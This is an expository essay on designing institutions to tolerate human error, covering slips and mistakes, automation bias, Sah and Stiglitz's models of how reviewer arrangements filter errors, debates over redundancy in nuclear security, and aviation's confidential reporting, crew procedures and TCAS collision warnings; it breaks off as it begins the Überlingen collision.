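# Designing for human error: fault-tolerant institutions, decision-support systems and the risk of relying on them too much

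## Human error, decision support and over-reliance: the basic ideas

A human error occurs when an action does not go as the person intended, or when a plan does not reach its goal. Hospitals, courts, airlines and welfare offices all depend on people who make such errors, so they have to organize their work to allow for them. They can add reviews, reports and appeals so that someone catches or undoes a wrong decision. They can also give decision-makers a computer system that warns or advises them. However, people who rely on the system too much may follow it when it is wrong, stop looking for what it misses, or lose the skill to do the work without it.

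The psychologist Donald Norman gives a small example of error in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He imagines leaving his university to buy fish. The route to the fish store is almost the same as his route home, so he doesn't plan the whole trip but relies on his habit of driving home and adds one turn off that route. If he is no longer thinking about the fish when he reaches the turn, he keeps driving out of habit and arrives home without any.

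The consequence there is a second trip. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason compares switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with moving the wrong control in a nuclear power plant. The lapse of attention may be equally ordinary in both cases, but the surroundings determine how much harm follows. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to infer a monumental blunder from a terrible result.

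### Limits of judgement, memory and attention

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes his aim of replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one that has the information and computing power of a real organism. The older theory assumed that people know every option, can work out what follows from each, and can rank the results on a single consistent scale. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected that people must search for their options and know the consequences only very imperfectly. Instead, they do what he called satisficing. They form an idea of how good an option they ought to find, search, and take the first one that meets it.

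Satisficing is sensible because searching takes time, but it lets through errors that look acceptable. A clerk who reads each application only until it looks good enough will pass some that are wrong.

Simon regarded organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". They split a problem among specialists and give each a goal concrete enough to pursue. This division can also cause conflict, as Simon had seen in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies kept disagreeing over playground money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Neither could calculate what moving a dollar from one purpose to the other would achieve.

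Working memory, which holds the things a person is keeping in mind and using, sets a tighter limit. The psychologist George Miller noticed that people can recall about seven "chunks" at once, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate over how to measure the limit and whether it comes from storage or from attention. The exact number hardly matters for an institution, because nobody can hold a long case file in mind at once.

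Attention also fades during long watches, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Laboratory research on it began in the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a display for rare signals, much as a radar operator does. The longer people watch, the smaller the share of signals they report, with a clear drop after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, notes that breaks and feedback on performance can reduce the effect, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.

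Researchers still dispute the cause. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. These problems need different remedies. Telling watchers to report every doubtful case would help if they were reluctant, but not if their minds had wandered. It would also lower the threshold for reporting, which leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. A miss occurs when a check lets through something it should have stopped, and a false alarm occurs when it stops or flags something that was in order.

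### Slips and mistakes

Norman's drive home was a slip, because the intention was right but the action departed from it. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. In one of the medical examples in Reason's chapter, a doctor makes a slip by writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior colleague who does not know that such patients need an adjustment. Reason also describes lapses, which are failures of memory, such as when a nurse forgets to give a dose on time. He groups them with slips because the plan was sound.

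People catch many of their own slips, as Norman points out, though sometimes an instant too late to stop the action. They can see that what is happening is not what they intended. Mistakes are harder to notice, because a doctor using the wrong formula thinks everything is going to plan, and it may take a colleague or a bad result to reveal the problem. The remedies therefore differ. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, recommends checklists, fewer interruptions and independent checks of completed work to deal with slips and lapses. For mistakes, it focuses on people's competence and calls discipline inappropriate, since nobody makes a mistake on purpose.

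Here, a check counts as independent only if it is no more likely to be wrong when the earlier check was wrong. A second doctor who learned the same wrong formula from the same teacher is not an independent check on the first, however carefully the second doctor reads the prescription.

### Blaming the person or redesigning the system

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. People who take the person approach blame the forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation of the nurse or operator nearest to it, and respond with posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations and ask why the defences failed.

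Reason grants that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and that it keeps responsibility away from managers. His main objection is that an organisation learns where its dangers lie only if staff report their errors and near misses, which they will not do without trust. Blaming individuals also ignores how regularly the same circumstances lead different people into error. If a railway signal is hard to see, and the driver who passed it at red is replaced, the next driver may miss it too. Reason still considers some unsafe acts egregious, and he wants organisations to have a "just culture", meaning a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy conduct.

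He pictures the defences as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people and procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely does harm, because the next slice usually covers it. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

Some of the holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create, often years earlier. Examples are too few staff, an alarm nobody trusts and a procedure nobody can follow. Active failures are hard to foresee in detail, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and repair them before anything goes wrong.

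The Swiss cheese image can mislead if it suggests that each added slice improves safety equally. How much another reviewer helps depends on whether the reviewers fail on the same cases. For example, short staffing may tire the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse on the same night, weakening all three checks. When one fault defeats several checks at once, it is called a common-cause failure.

People prevent accidents as well as cause them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, though few of their solutions would work without it. Reason largely agrees. He credits much of the safety of organisations with unusually few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and naval aircraft carriers, to staff who adjust in time to changing events. A rule that forbids every departure from routine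 will prevent some errors, but it will also stop staff from making some of the adjustments that avert accidents.

### Error tolerance

A tool or institution is error-tolerant if it catches, limits or reverses a single mistake before it does lasting harm. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman aimed to help designers reduce both the occurrence of errors and their effects. He had earlier described an experimental text editor that lacked this tolerance. A writer who typed the word "edit" into a manuscript, unaware that the program was waiting for a command, deleted the whole manuscript and then disabled the undo function that could have restored it.

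The means of error tolerance are prevention, detection, limitation of harm, reversal and learning. In the earlier example of the tenfold prescription, an order form that lists the usual doses prevents a misplaced decimal point, though it makes it easier to pick the wrong line. A pharmacist who compares the dose with the patient's weight may detect the error. A nurse who gives the drug slowly and watches the patient can limit the harm by stopping before the whole dose has gone in. Reversal would need an antidote, and for many drugs there is none. Courts can reverse errors more easily, since a higher court can set a judgment aside on appeal, although it cannot give back time already spent in prison. Learning comes from reports, including reports of near misses, which Reason calls "free lessons" because they reveal errors without anyone being harmed.

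These means are poor substitutes for one another. When nobody can reverse the harm, protection depends on stopping the error in time, and a good appeals procedure helps little.

### Decision-support systems and the person's role

A decision-support system is software that warns, scores or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. It falls between unaided judgement and full automation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, divide a decision into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Software can take over each stage to varying degrees. A program that collects a patient's test results on one screen helps only with acquiring information. A risk score adds analysis. If the program advises admitting the patient, it has already recommended an action, and the doctor only has to agree or refuse.

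The case for such systems follows from the limits above, because software does not tire during a long watch and can keep far more in memory than any reader of a file. The reasons for keeping a person involved are more mixed. Romeo and Conti mention safety, ethical and legal objections to full automation. Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, adds three more. People can gain justified confidence in a system only by working alongside it for a time; experienced officials know things that no database contains; and people may not want to be shut out of running their own societies. These reasons are reasonable, but they do not show that the person will notice when the system is wrong, which institutions often count on.

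A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. In other arrangements, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A decision that needs approval has no effect until the person signs it, but a monitored system's decision stands even if the monitor is distracted. Monitoring is therefore vulnerable to the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of watching. Approval has another weakness, because someone with two hundred cases to sign in a day can sign them without reading them.

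### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, or no longer looking for what it fails to flag. Acting on wrong advice without checking it against other information is called an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no warning is called an error of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by recording a tumour that the software has marked in healthy tissue, and an error of omission by missing a real tumour that the software left unmarked. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no advice to question.

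Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Romeo and Conti use the term for over-reliance in general, and treat complacency, or reduced attention to the system, as the same thing. The tendency is distinct from the act of following wrong advice, which people also do for other reasons, such as having no time to check it. Experiments that plant errors in a computer's advice can measure how often people follow the wrong advice. Romeo and Conti connect the bias with heavy mental load and with how hard the output is to verify. They also note that users trust a more accurate system more and examine its output less closely.

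Under-reliance is ignoring or overriding a system when it is right. One cause is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after too many unhelpful ones. Lowering a warning threshold to catch more problems may therefore lead to more being missed, if users stop reading the warnings.

Romeo and Conti use the term "calibrated trust" for relying on a system when, and only when, it is accurate. This is hard to practise because users don't know, when deciding, whether a given piece of advice is right. Someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is more accurate than they are will make fewer errors than they would unaided, but will catch none of the system's errors. Cognitive forcing is meant to preserve the user's judgement as a second opinion. It is an interface or procedure that makes people think first, for instance by recording their own answer before they see the system's.

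### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument that automation can make the human part of a job harder in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer also makes errors, which become part of the plant. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. The main tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

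Taking over manual control requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, because people easily recall what they use often. Operators also lose track of what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this, but an emergency leaves no time to do so. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than they would in ordinary running.

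Operators also struggle to monitor an automated plant. Nobody can watch a display for hours when almost nothing happens on it, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

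The argument applies only partly to decision support. A doctor or judge who receives advice still handles every case and so keeps some practice, unlike an operator who touches the controls once a year. Bainbridge also thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and many official decisions allow days. But she remarked that an operator who follows instructions gets no practice in being "intelligent", and the same applies to anyone who agrees with a recommendation without working through the case. Skill loss, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with a system, can stay hidden as long as the system is running. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

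Bainbridge mainly recommends giving operators practice and making faults visible. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that is not feasible. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful automatic systems may require the most spending on training, because operators rarely need to step in. No one can program a simulator with a fault that no one has thought of, so for such faults she recommends teaching general strategies of diagnosis rather than fixed responses.

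## How the number and arrangement of reviewers changes which errors get through

An institution that distrusts one person's judgement can add a second reviewer, but it must then decide what to do when the two disagree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, showed that this choice affects which errors get through. It models an organisation that receives both good and bad proposals, which could be loan applications, benefit claims or drug orders. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Reviewers have some skill, so p₁ is larger than p₂, but they sometimes reject good proposals and approve bad ones. They tell each other only their yes-or-no verdict, and their mistakes are independent.

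If both reviewers must approve, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a good proposal gets through with probability p₁² and a bad one with p₂². If one approval is enough, which they call a polyarchy, a proposal gets through when the first reviewer says yes, or when the first says no and the second says yes. The probability is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₁ = p₁(2 − p₁) for a good proposal and p₂(2 − p₂) for a bad one.

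The table shows the results of several arrangements when each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The figures in the last column are for the case where half the proposals are good and reviewing stops once further verdicts could not change the outcome.

| Arrangement | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Average reviews per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 1 |
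| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% | 1.55 |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% | 1.45 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 2.25 |
| Either of two pairs, where both in a pair must approve | 96.4% | 7.8% | 2.31 |

When both reviewers must approve, fewer errors get through, but more sound work is rejected. Letting either reviewer approve has the opposite effect, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in both cases.

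### Choosing between the two rules

The better rule depends on how many proposals are good and what each error costs. Let a be the share of good proposals, x₁ the gain from approving a good one and x₂ the loss from approving a bad one. The average value per proposal is then:

- Both must approve: a·x₁·p₁² − (1 − a)·x₂·p₂²
- Either may approve: a·x₁·p₁(2 − p₁) − (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(2 − p₂)

Subtracting one from the other shows that letting either approve is better when

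a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂).

Both rules accept a proposal that two reviewers like and reject one that neither likes, so they differ only when the reviewers split. The better rule therefore depends on whether the proposals that split the reviewers are worth accepting on average. In the example, the reviewers split on 18 of every 100 good proposals and 32 of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal, a proposal that splits them is more likely to be bad, so the organisation should require both approvals. With equal stakes, letting either reviewer approve becomes better once more than 64% of proposals are good. If a bad approval loses ten times what a good one gains, that threshold rises to about 95%.

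*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) gives a shorter test for when good and bad proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal. Letting either reviewer approve a proposal is better than requiring both to approve it if p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, which means that each reviewer rejects good proposals more often than they approve bad ones. A second chance at approval offsets that strictness. In the example, the sum is 1.1, so the reviewers are slightly too lenient and requiring both to approve is better.

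### Committees and mixed arrangements

A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it takes more than twice as many reviews. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the burden of extra reviews is ignored, it also does better than both two-person rules when between about 28% and 93% of proposals are good.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied committees of n members that accept a proposal when at least k approve. A simple majority is best when the stakes on good and bad proposals balance and members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one. As the committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should grow too, but by less than the number of new members. A committee of nine of the reviewers described above would accept 56% of bad proposals if it still required only two approvals,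 and would reject 61% of good ones if it required all nine.

The last row of the table combines the two basic rules. If one pair of reviewers rejects a proposal, it goes to another pair. Sah and Stiglitz compare this loosely to a market economy, in which an inventor can take an idea to a second firm after the first turns it down. They prove that an organisation could make its errors as rare as it liked by adding enough such layers, provided its members do better than chance. The cost of all those reviews prevents this. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, adds that people also garble what they tell each other, so perfect decisions might be out of reach even if reviews were free.

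### When the second reviewer copies the first

These figures all depend on the reviewers being independent. Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first with probability c, and otherwise judges the proposal afresh. A bad proposal then passes both with probability

c·p₂ + (1 − c)·p₂².

At c = 0.5 this is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, three times the 0.04 for independent reviewers. Of every 100 bad proposals, the first reviewer lets through 20. An independent colleague would catch 16 of those, but one who copies half the time catches only 8. The share of good proposals that pass both reviewers rises from 81% to 85.5%, because the pair behaves more like a single reviewer.

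Committees have the same problem. If the chair of a three-person committee votes first and each of the others copies the chair half the time, a majority approves 17.6% of bad proposals and 91.8% of good ones. The chair alone would approve 20% and 90%, so the other two members add little.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If half the bad proposals are crude and half contain a skilful forgery, and each reviewer passes 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, the average is still 20%, but 6.25% of bad proposals now pass both reviewers. Two readers of a mammogram may overlook the same faint tumour, even if neither knows what the other wrote.

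A reviewer may copy a computer program's recommendation instead of another person's. Suppose a program recommends approving 20% of bad applications, and an equally accurate official must sign each approval. If the official judges every application independently, 4% of bad ones get through. This rises to 12% if the official signs half of the recommendations unread, and to 20% if the official signs them all unread. In that last case, only the program is checking the applications, although every approved file still carries two approvals. Cognitive forcing, such as making the official record a verdict before seeing the program's, is intended to reduce this copying.

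The comparison changes if the program is better than the official. Suppose the program passes only 5% of bad applications, while the official alone would pass 20%. An official who always copies the program will also pass 5%. If the official instead judges independently, the two together will pass only 1% of bad applications, but they will also reject more good ones.

### Correcting errors later

Institutions can also reverse errors after the decision. If someone notices an error with probability d, and the institution then reverses it with probability r, a fraction 1 − dr of errors remains uncorrected. For example, if d = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 60% remain.

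Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a good appeals body cannot make up for a failure to notice errors. If a tribunal reverses nine out of ten wrong decisions brought to it, but only one wronged person in ten appeals, 91% of the errors will stand. This is a risk with welfare debts when people do not know that theirs are wrong. The chance of noticing also differs between the two kinds of error. An applicant who is rejected knows it and has a reason to complain. Nobody complains about getting a loan they should not have had, so the bank has to look for those errors itself.

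Later correction affects which rule is best at the start, so the harm from each kind of error should be multiplied by the share of those errors that lasts. In the example with equal stakes and equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the two sides of the earlier condition are 0.09 and 0.16, which favours requiring both approvals. If audits later undo half of the bad approvals and nothing undoes the wrongful rejections, the two sides become 0.09 and 0.08, and letting either reviewer approve is slightly better. An institution can use a lenient first check if it can reverse its decisions, but otherwise it needs independent checks beforehand, such as the conferences that officers hold over a nuclear warning.

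The formula treats a reversed error as if it had never happened, which understates the harm when the person has lost a home or a year's income in the meantime. An appeal also gives less protection when the appeals officer relies on the same computer output as the original decision-maker, because the officer may repeat the error.

### Landau's case for duplication in government

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in public administration in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with a flight on which the rudder had gone wrong, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He thought redundancy could make government more reliable too. When two agencies have overlapping duties, one can act if the other fails, even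 though the overlap may look wasteful.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, made the argument more combatively. They called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine in public administration, because an organisation that removes every spare person and part becomes "error-intolerant", and a single failure can then endanger all of it. In one of their examples, Chrysler had eliminated its inventory of parts, so a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They accepted that spending on reliability has an optimum, and recommended that independent experts look for the failures that could destroy a whole programme and add backups there rather than everywhere.

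Backups reduce the risk of failure only to the extent that they fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains how engineers calculate the benefit. If a part fails once in 10,000 uses, two parts should fail together once in 100 million, but only if nothing connects their failures. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. An identical backup had already failed in the same way, or did so within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up soon afterwards. People can also introduce the same fault into several parts, as when the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines on a Lockheed airliner without the seals that prevent leaks.

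Engineers try to avoid this by building backups to different designs. Experiments show that varied designs make systems safer than identical parts do, though not as safe as full independence would. Airlines apply the idea to people by having different mechanics maintain the two engines of aircraft that fly long ocean routes. Institutions could similarly give reviewers different training or sources of information.

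### Sagan's problem of redundancy

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His three objections also apply to reviewers.

An extra component can cause a failure that defeats the whole system. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With four engines, the aircraft is very unlikely to lose all its power, but there are more engines to explode. The total chance of disaster is 3.9% with four engines and 2.8% with two. A guard secretly working for the attackers can likewise defeat the whole system, and each new recruit adds to the chance of having one.

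People may also shirk when they know that others are checking. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan gives the example of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that the US Air Force accidentally flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Everyone assumed that someone else would check the type of missile, and the pilots thought they were carrying conventional ones. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the same thing happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 reviewers had missed switches that were apparently upside down. Norman has no direct evidence that the number of reviewers was to blame, and a shared blind spot would also explain the failure.

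In the earlier model, one careful reviewer passes 20% of bad proposals. If two reviewers must both approve, adding the second lets more bad proposals through only if shirking leads each of them to pass more than about 45%. Moderate shirking reduces the benefit of a second reviewer but doesn't eliminate it.

Sagan's remaining objection is that people take greater risks when they feel protected. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a disputed example. Downer suggests that NASA was overconfident because the rubber seals known to be troublesome each had a backup. Landau and Chisholm blame NASA's turn towards efficiency. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency under pressure to economise may be more willing to trust an existing backup.

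Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and added two dangers. A site that makes its guards work longer hours may tire them, and one that recruits in a hurry may vet and train its new guards poorly. However, he objected that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were. In one of Sagan's calculations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. With that change, the force reaches about 92% effectiveness with five guards and declines only slowly after that.

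Bunn also pointed out that a larger force may cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty probably is not. With more staff, a site can also require two people to be present for every critical task. He recommended settling the question with mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already carried out.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reviews other critics of Sagan. Some thought he had exaggerated the pitfalls, and others doubted that guards count as redundant, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that infiltration could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking mainly made the force inefficient and worsened the effect of infiltration, and overconfidence alone did not cause a decline. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, so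 it clarifies what they imply but is not evidence of how real guards behave.

### Fallible leaders and centralised political systems

Sah applies the same reasoning to whole societies. He compares political leaders, senior officials and planners to investment managers who each look after part of a country's wealth. If many managers act independently, their good and bad results partly cancel out. If one manager controls everything, the average return may be the same, but the results vary much more. Using four equally able and independent managers instead of one, for example, halves the usual spread of returns. Sah concludes that, other things being equal, centralised political systems perform more erratically, but not necessarily worse on average.

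Volatility can still lower the average over time. A very bad ruler may damage a country's economy or credit so badly that the country performs poorly for decades, even under better successors. Centralisation also affects who those successors are, because when one person appoints many others, the quality of the whole organisation depends on how well that person judges ability.

Defenders of central authority reply that it allows better coordination and that a country can select a few leaders carefully, as imperial China tried to do with its examinations. Sah answers that coordination causes delay and depends on communication, which is fallible. Candidates also learn to pass the tests through coaching, and nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need later. A larger and more varied group of leaders is more likely to have those abilities.

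As evidence, Sah observes that most developing countries had highly centralised governments after the Second World War. A few, such as South Korea and Singapore, did very well, and most did poorly. This fits his prediction of a wide spread in performance, but it is weak support because he does not compare it with the spread among decentralised countries. His argument also depends on leaders making different mistakes, since a hundred officials who follow the same doctrine offer little more protection than one.

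### Strategic behaviour, effort and delay

The basic model treats p₁, p₂ and the supply of proposals as fixed, but in practice people respond to the rules. Sah and Stiglitz expected inventors to develop the kinds of project most likely to win approval. A lenient system may therefore attract more bad proposals, which would weaken the case for leniency.

Adding reviewers can also change how carefully each one works. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each choose how carefully to look for an error and all suffer the same penalty if everyone misses it. Each new member makes the others less careful, because one person's effort now matters less. Whether the team becomes less reliable depends on how much effort extra care takes. If halving one's misses takes the same effort at every level of care, adding members does not change the team's failure rate. If each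 further halving takes more effort than the last, a larger team is more reliable, and if it takes less, a larger team is less reliable. These results depend on a shared penalty, so an institution that can trace a miss to the reviewer responsible may be able to avoid the problem.

Officials' aims may also differ from those of the government they serve. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. Duplication can help when the agencies' aims conflict with the leader's. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims, since the agencies may then leave the work to each other and achieve less together than one would alone. A leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second one.

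Each review also takes time, and some decisions lose value while they wait. A committee that would improve a decision about a new road could harm a patient who needs a drug within minutes. Sah and Stiglitz also note that the order of work affects the expense. Every member of a committee examines every proposal, whereas the upper level of a hierarchy sees only what the lower level has approved. In the earlier example with equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the second reviewer in a hierarchy would see 55% of all proposals.

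## Airliners: error reports, crew procedures and collision warnings

Commercial aviation treats human error as an ordinary part of flying. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own errors to an agency that has no power to punish them, and crews check each other's actions throughout a flight. If pilots and controllers all overlook another aircraft, an onboard computer can instruct the pilots to climb or descend.

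### Confidential error reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that investigators learned a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines.

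The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union argued that the FAA should not receive the reports, since it could also fine pilots or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

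Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can send reports. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes how specialists process them. They first screen the reports for hazards and alert the organisations concerned if a danger is urgent. They then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and classify the result for a searchable public database. According to Boldmethod, a publisher for pilots, NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and destroys the original report.

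The returned strip is proof of reporting, which the person may need if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions listed by NASA (2016):

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
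- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose therefore gets no protection, which is in keeping with Reason's idea of a just culture.

By 2012 the system had received a million reports. Its director, Linda Connell, told NBAA (2012), an association for business aviation, that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with prompting the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing. Many airlines now run similar programmes, in which managers, the FAA and usually a union review the reports together.

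Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often an error occurs. A rise may mean that people are making more errors or that they are more willing to admit them. Crews also cannot report errors they never noticed.

### Crew resource management, checklists and cross-checking

In 1978 a United Airlines crew dealing with a landing-gear problem circled near Portland, Oregon, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The captain had not responded properly to his colleagues' comments about the fuel, and they had not insisted. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management (CRM), which trains captains to share work and invite correction, and trains junior colleagues to speak up clearly. Crews can practise this in a simulator by flying a complete trip in which something goes wrong.

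Checklists mainly guard against memory lapses. Typically, one pilot reads out an item and the other confirms the setting. The crew also divides the work of flying, with one pilot controlling the aircraft while the other monitors its path and instruments and often handles the radio. If the first pilot sets the wrong altitude, the second has a chance to notice before the aircraft reaches it.

Two pilots are only partly independent checks on each other, since they may read the same faulty instrument or mishear the same radio call. The check becomes less independent when the copilot defers to the captain, like a reviewer who copies a colleague's verdict. Crew resource management (CRM) is meant to reduce this deference while leaving the captain the authority to decide.

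### Accident rates

The table below covers accidents on scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes weighing more than 5.7 tonnes. The figures for the first two years come from ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and those for 2025 come from an ICAO release from July 2026.

| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
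| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Annual figures fluctuate because fatal accidents are rare. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025, but deaths rose because one accident in 2025 killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and found that fatal ones rose from seven to eight.

The long-term fall is much clearer. The statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

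No one can say how much of this fall is due to error reports, CRM or collision warnings. Over the same decades, airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and devices that warn of rising ground. These measures spread in overlapping periods, and no comparable group of airlines lacked only one of them. Some measures also contribute to others, as when error reports lead to a new cockpit rule. Even a very effective measure might take years to reduce the number of fatal accidents noticeably.

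### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence for when controllers and pilots have both failed to keep aircraft apart. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, the FAA issued a rule requiring TCAS on large airliners. European states phased in a similar requirement from 2000.

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with information such as altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and the direction of the signal to calculate its bearing. Every second, it estimates how soon each aircraft will be at its closest.

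At high altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when that time falls below 48 seconds. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows at 35 seconds, usually an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots should respond within five seconds and normally change height at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can later call for a faster climb or descent, and announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

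TCAS doesn't use the controllers' radar or telephone lines, so a fault on the ground does not disable it. It can therefore serve as an independent check on the controller. However, its instructions protect both aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying two pilots and cargo collided with a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people near Überlingen in southern Germany. The aircraft had been approaching each other at 36,000 feet, and a control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision.

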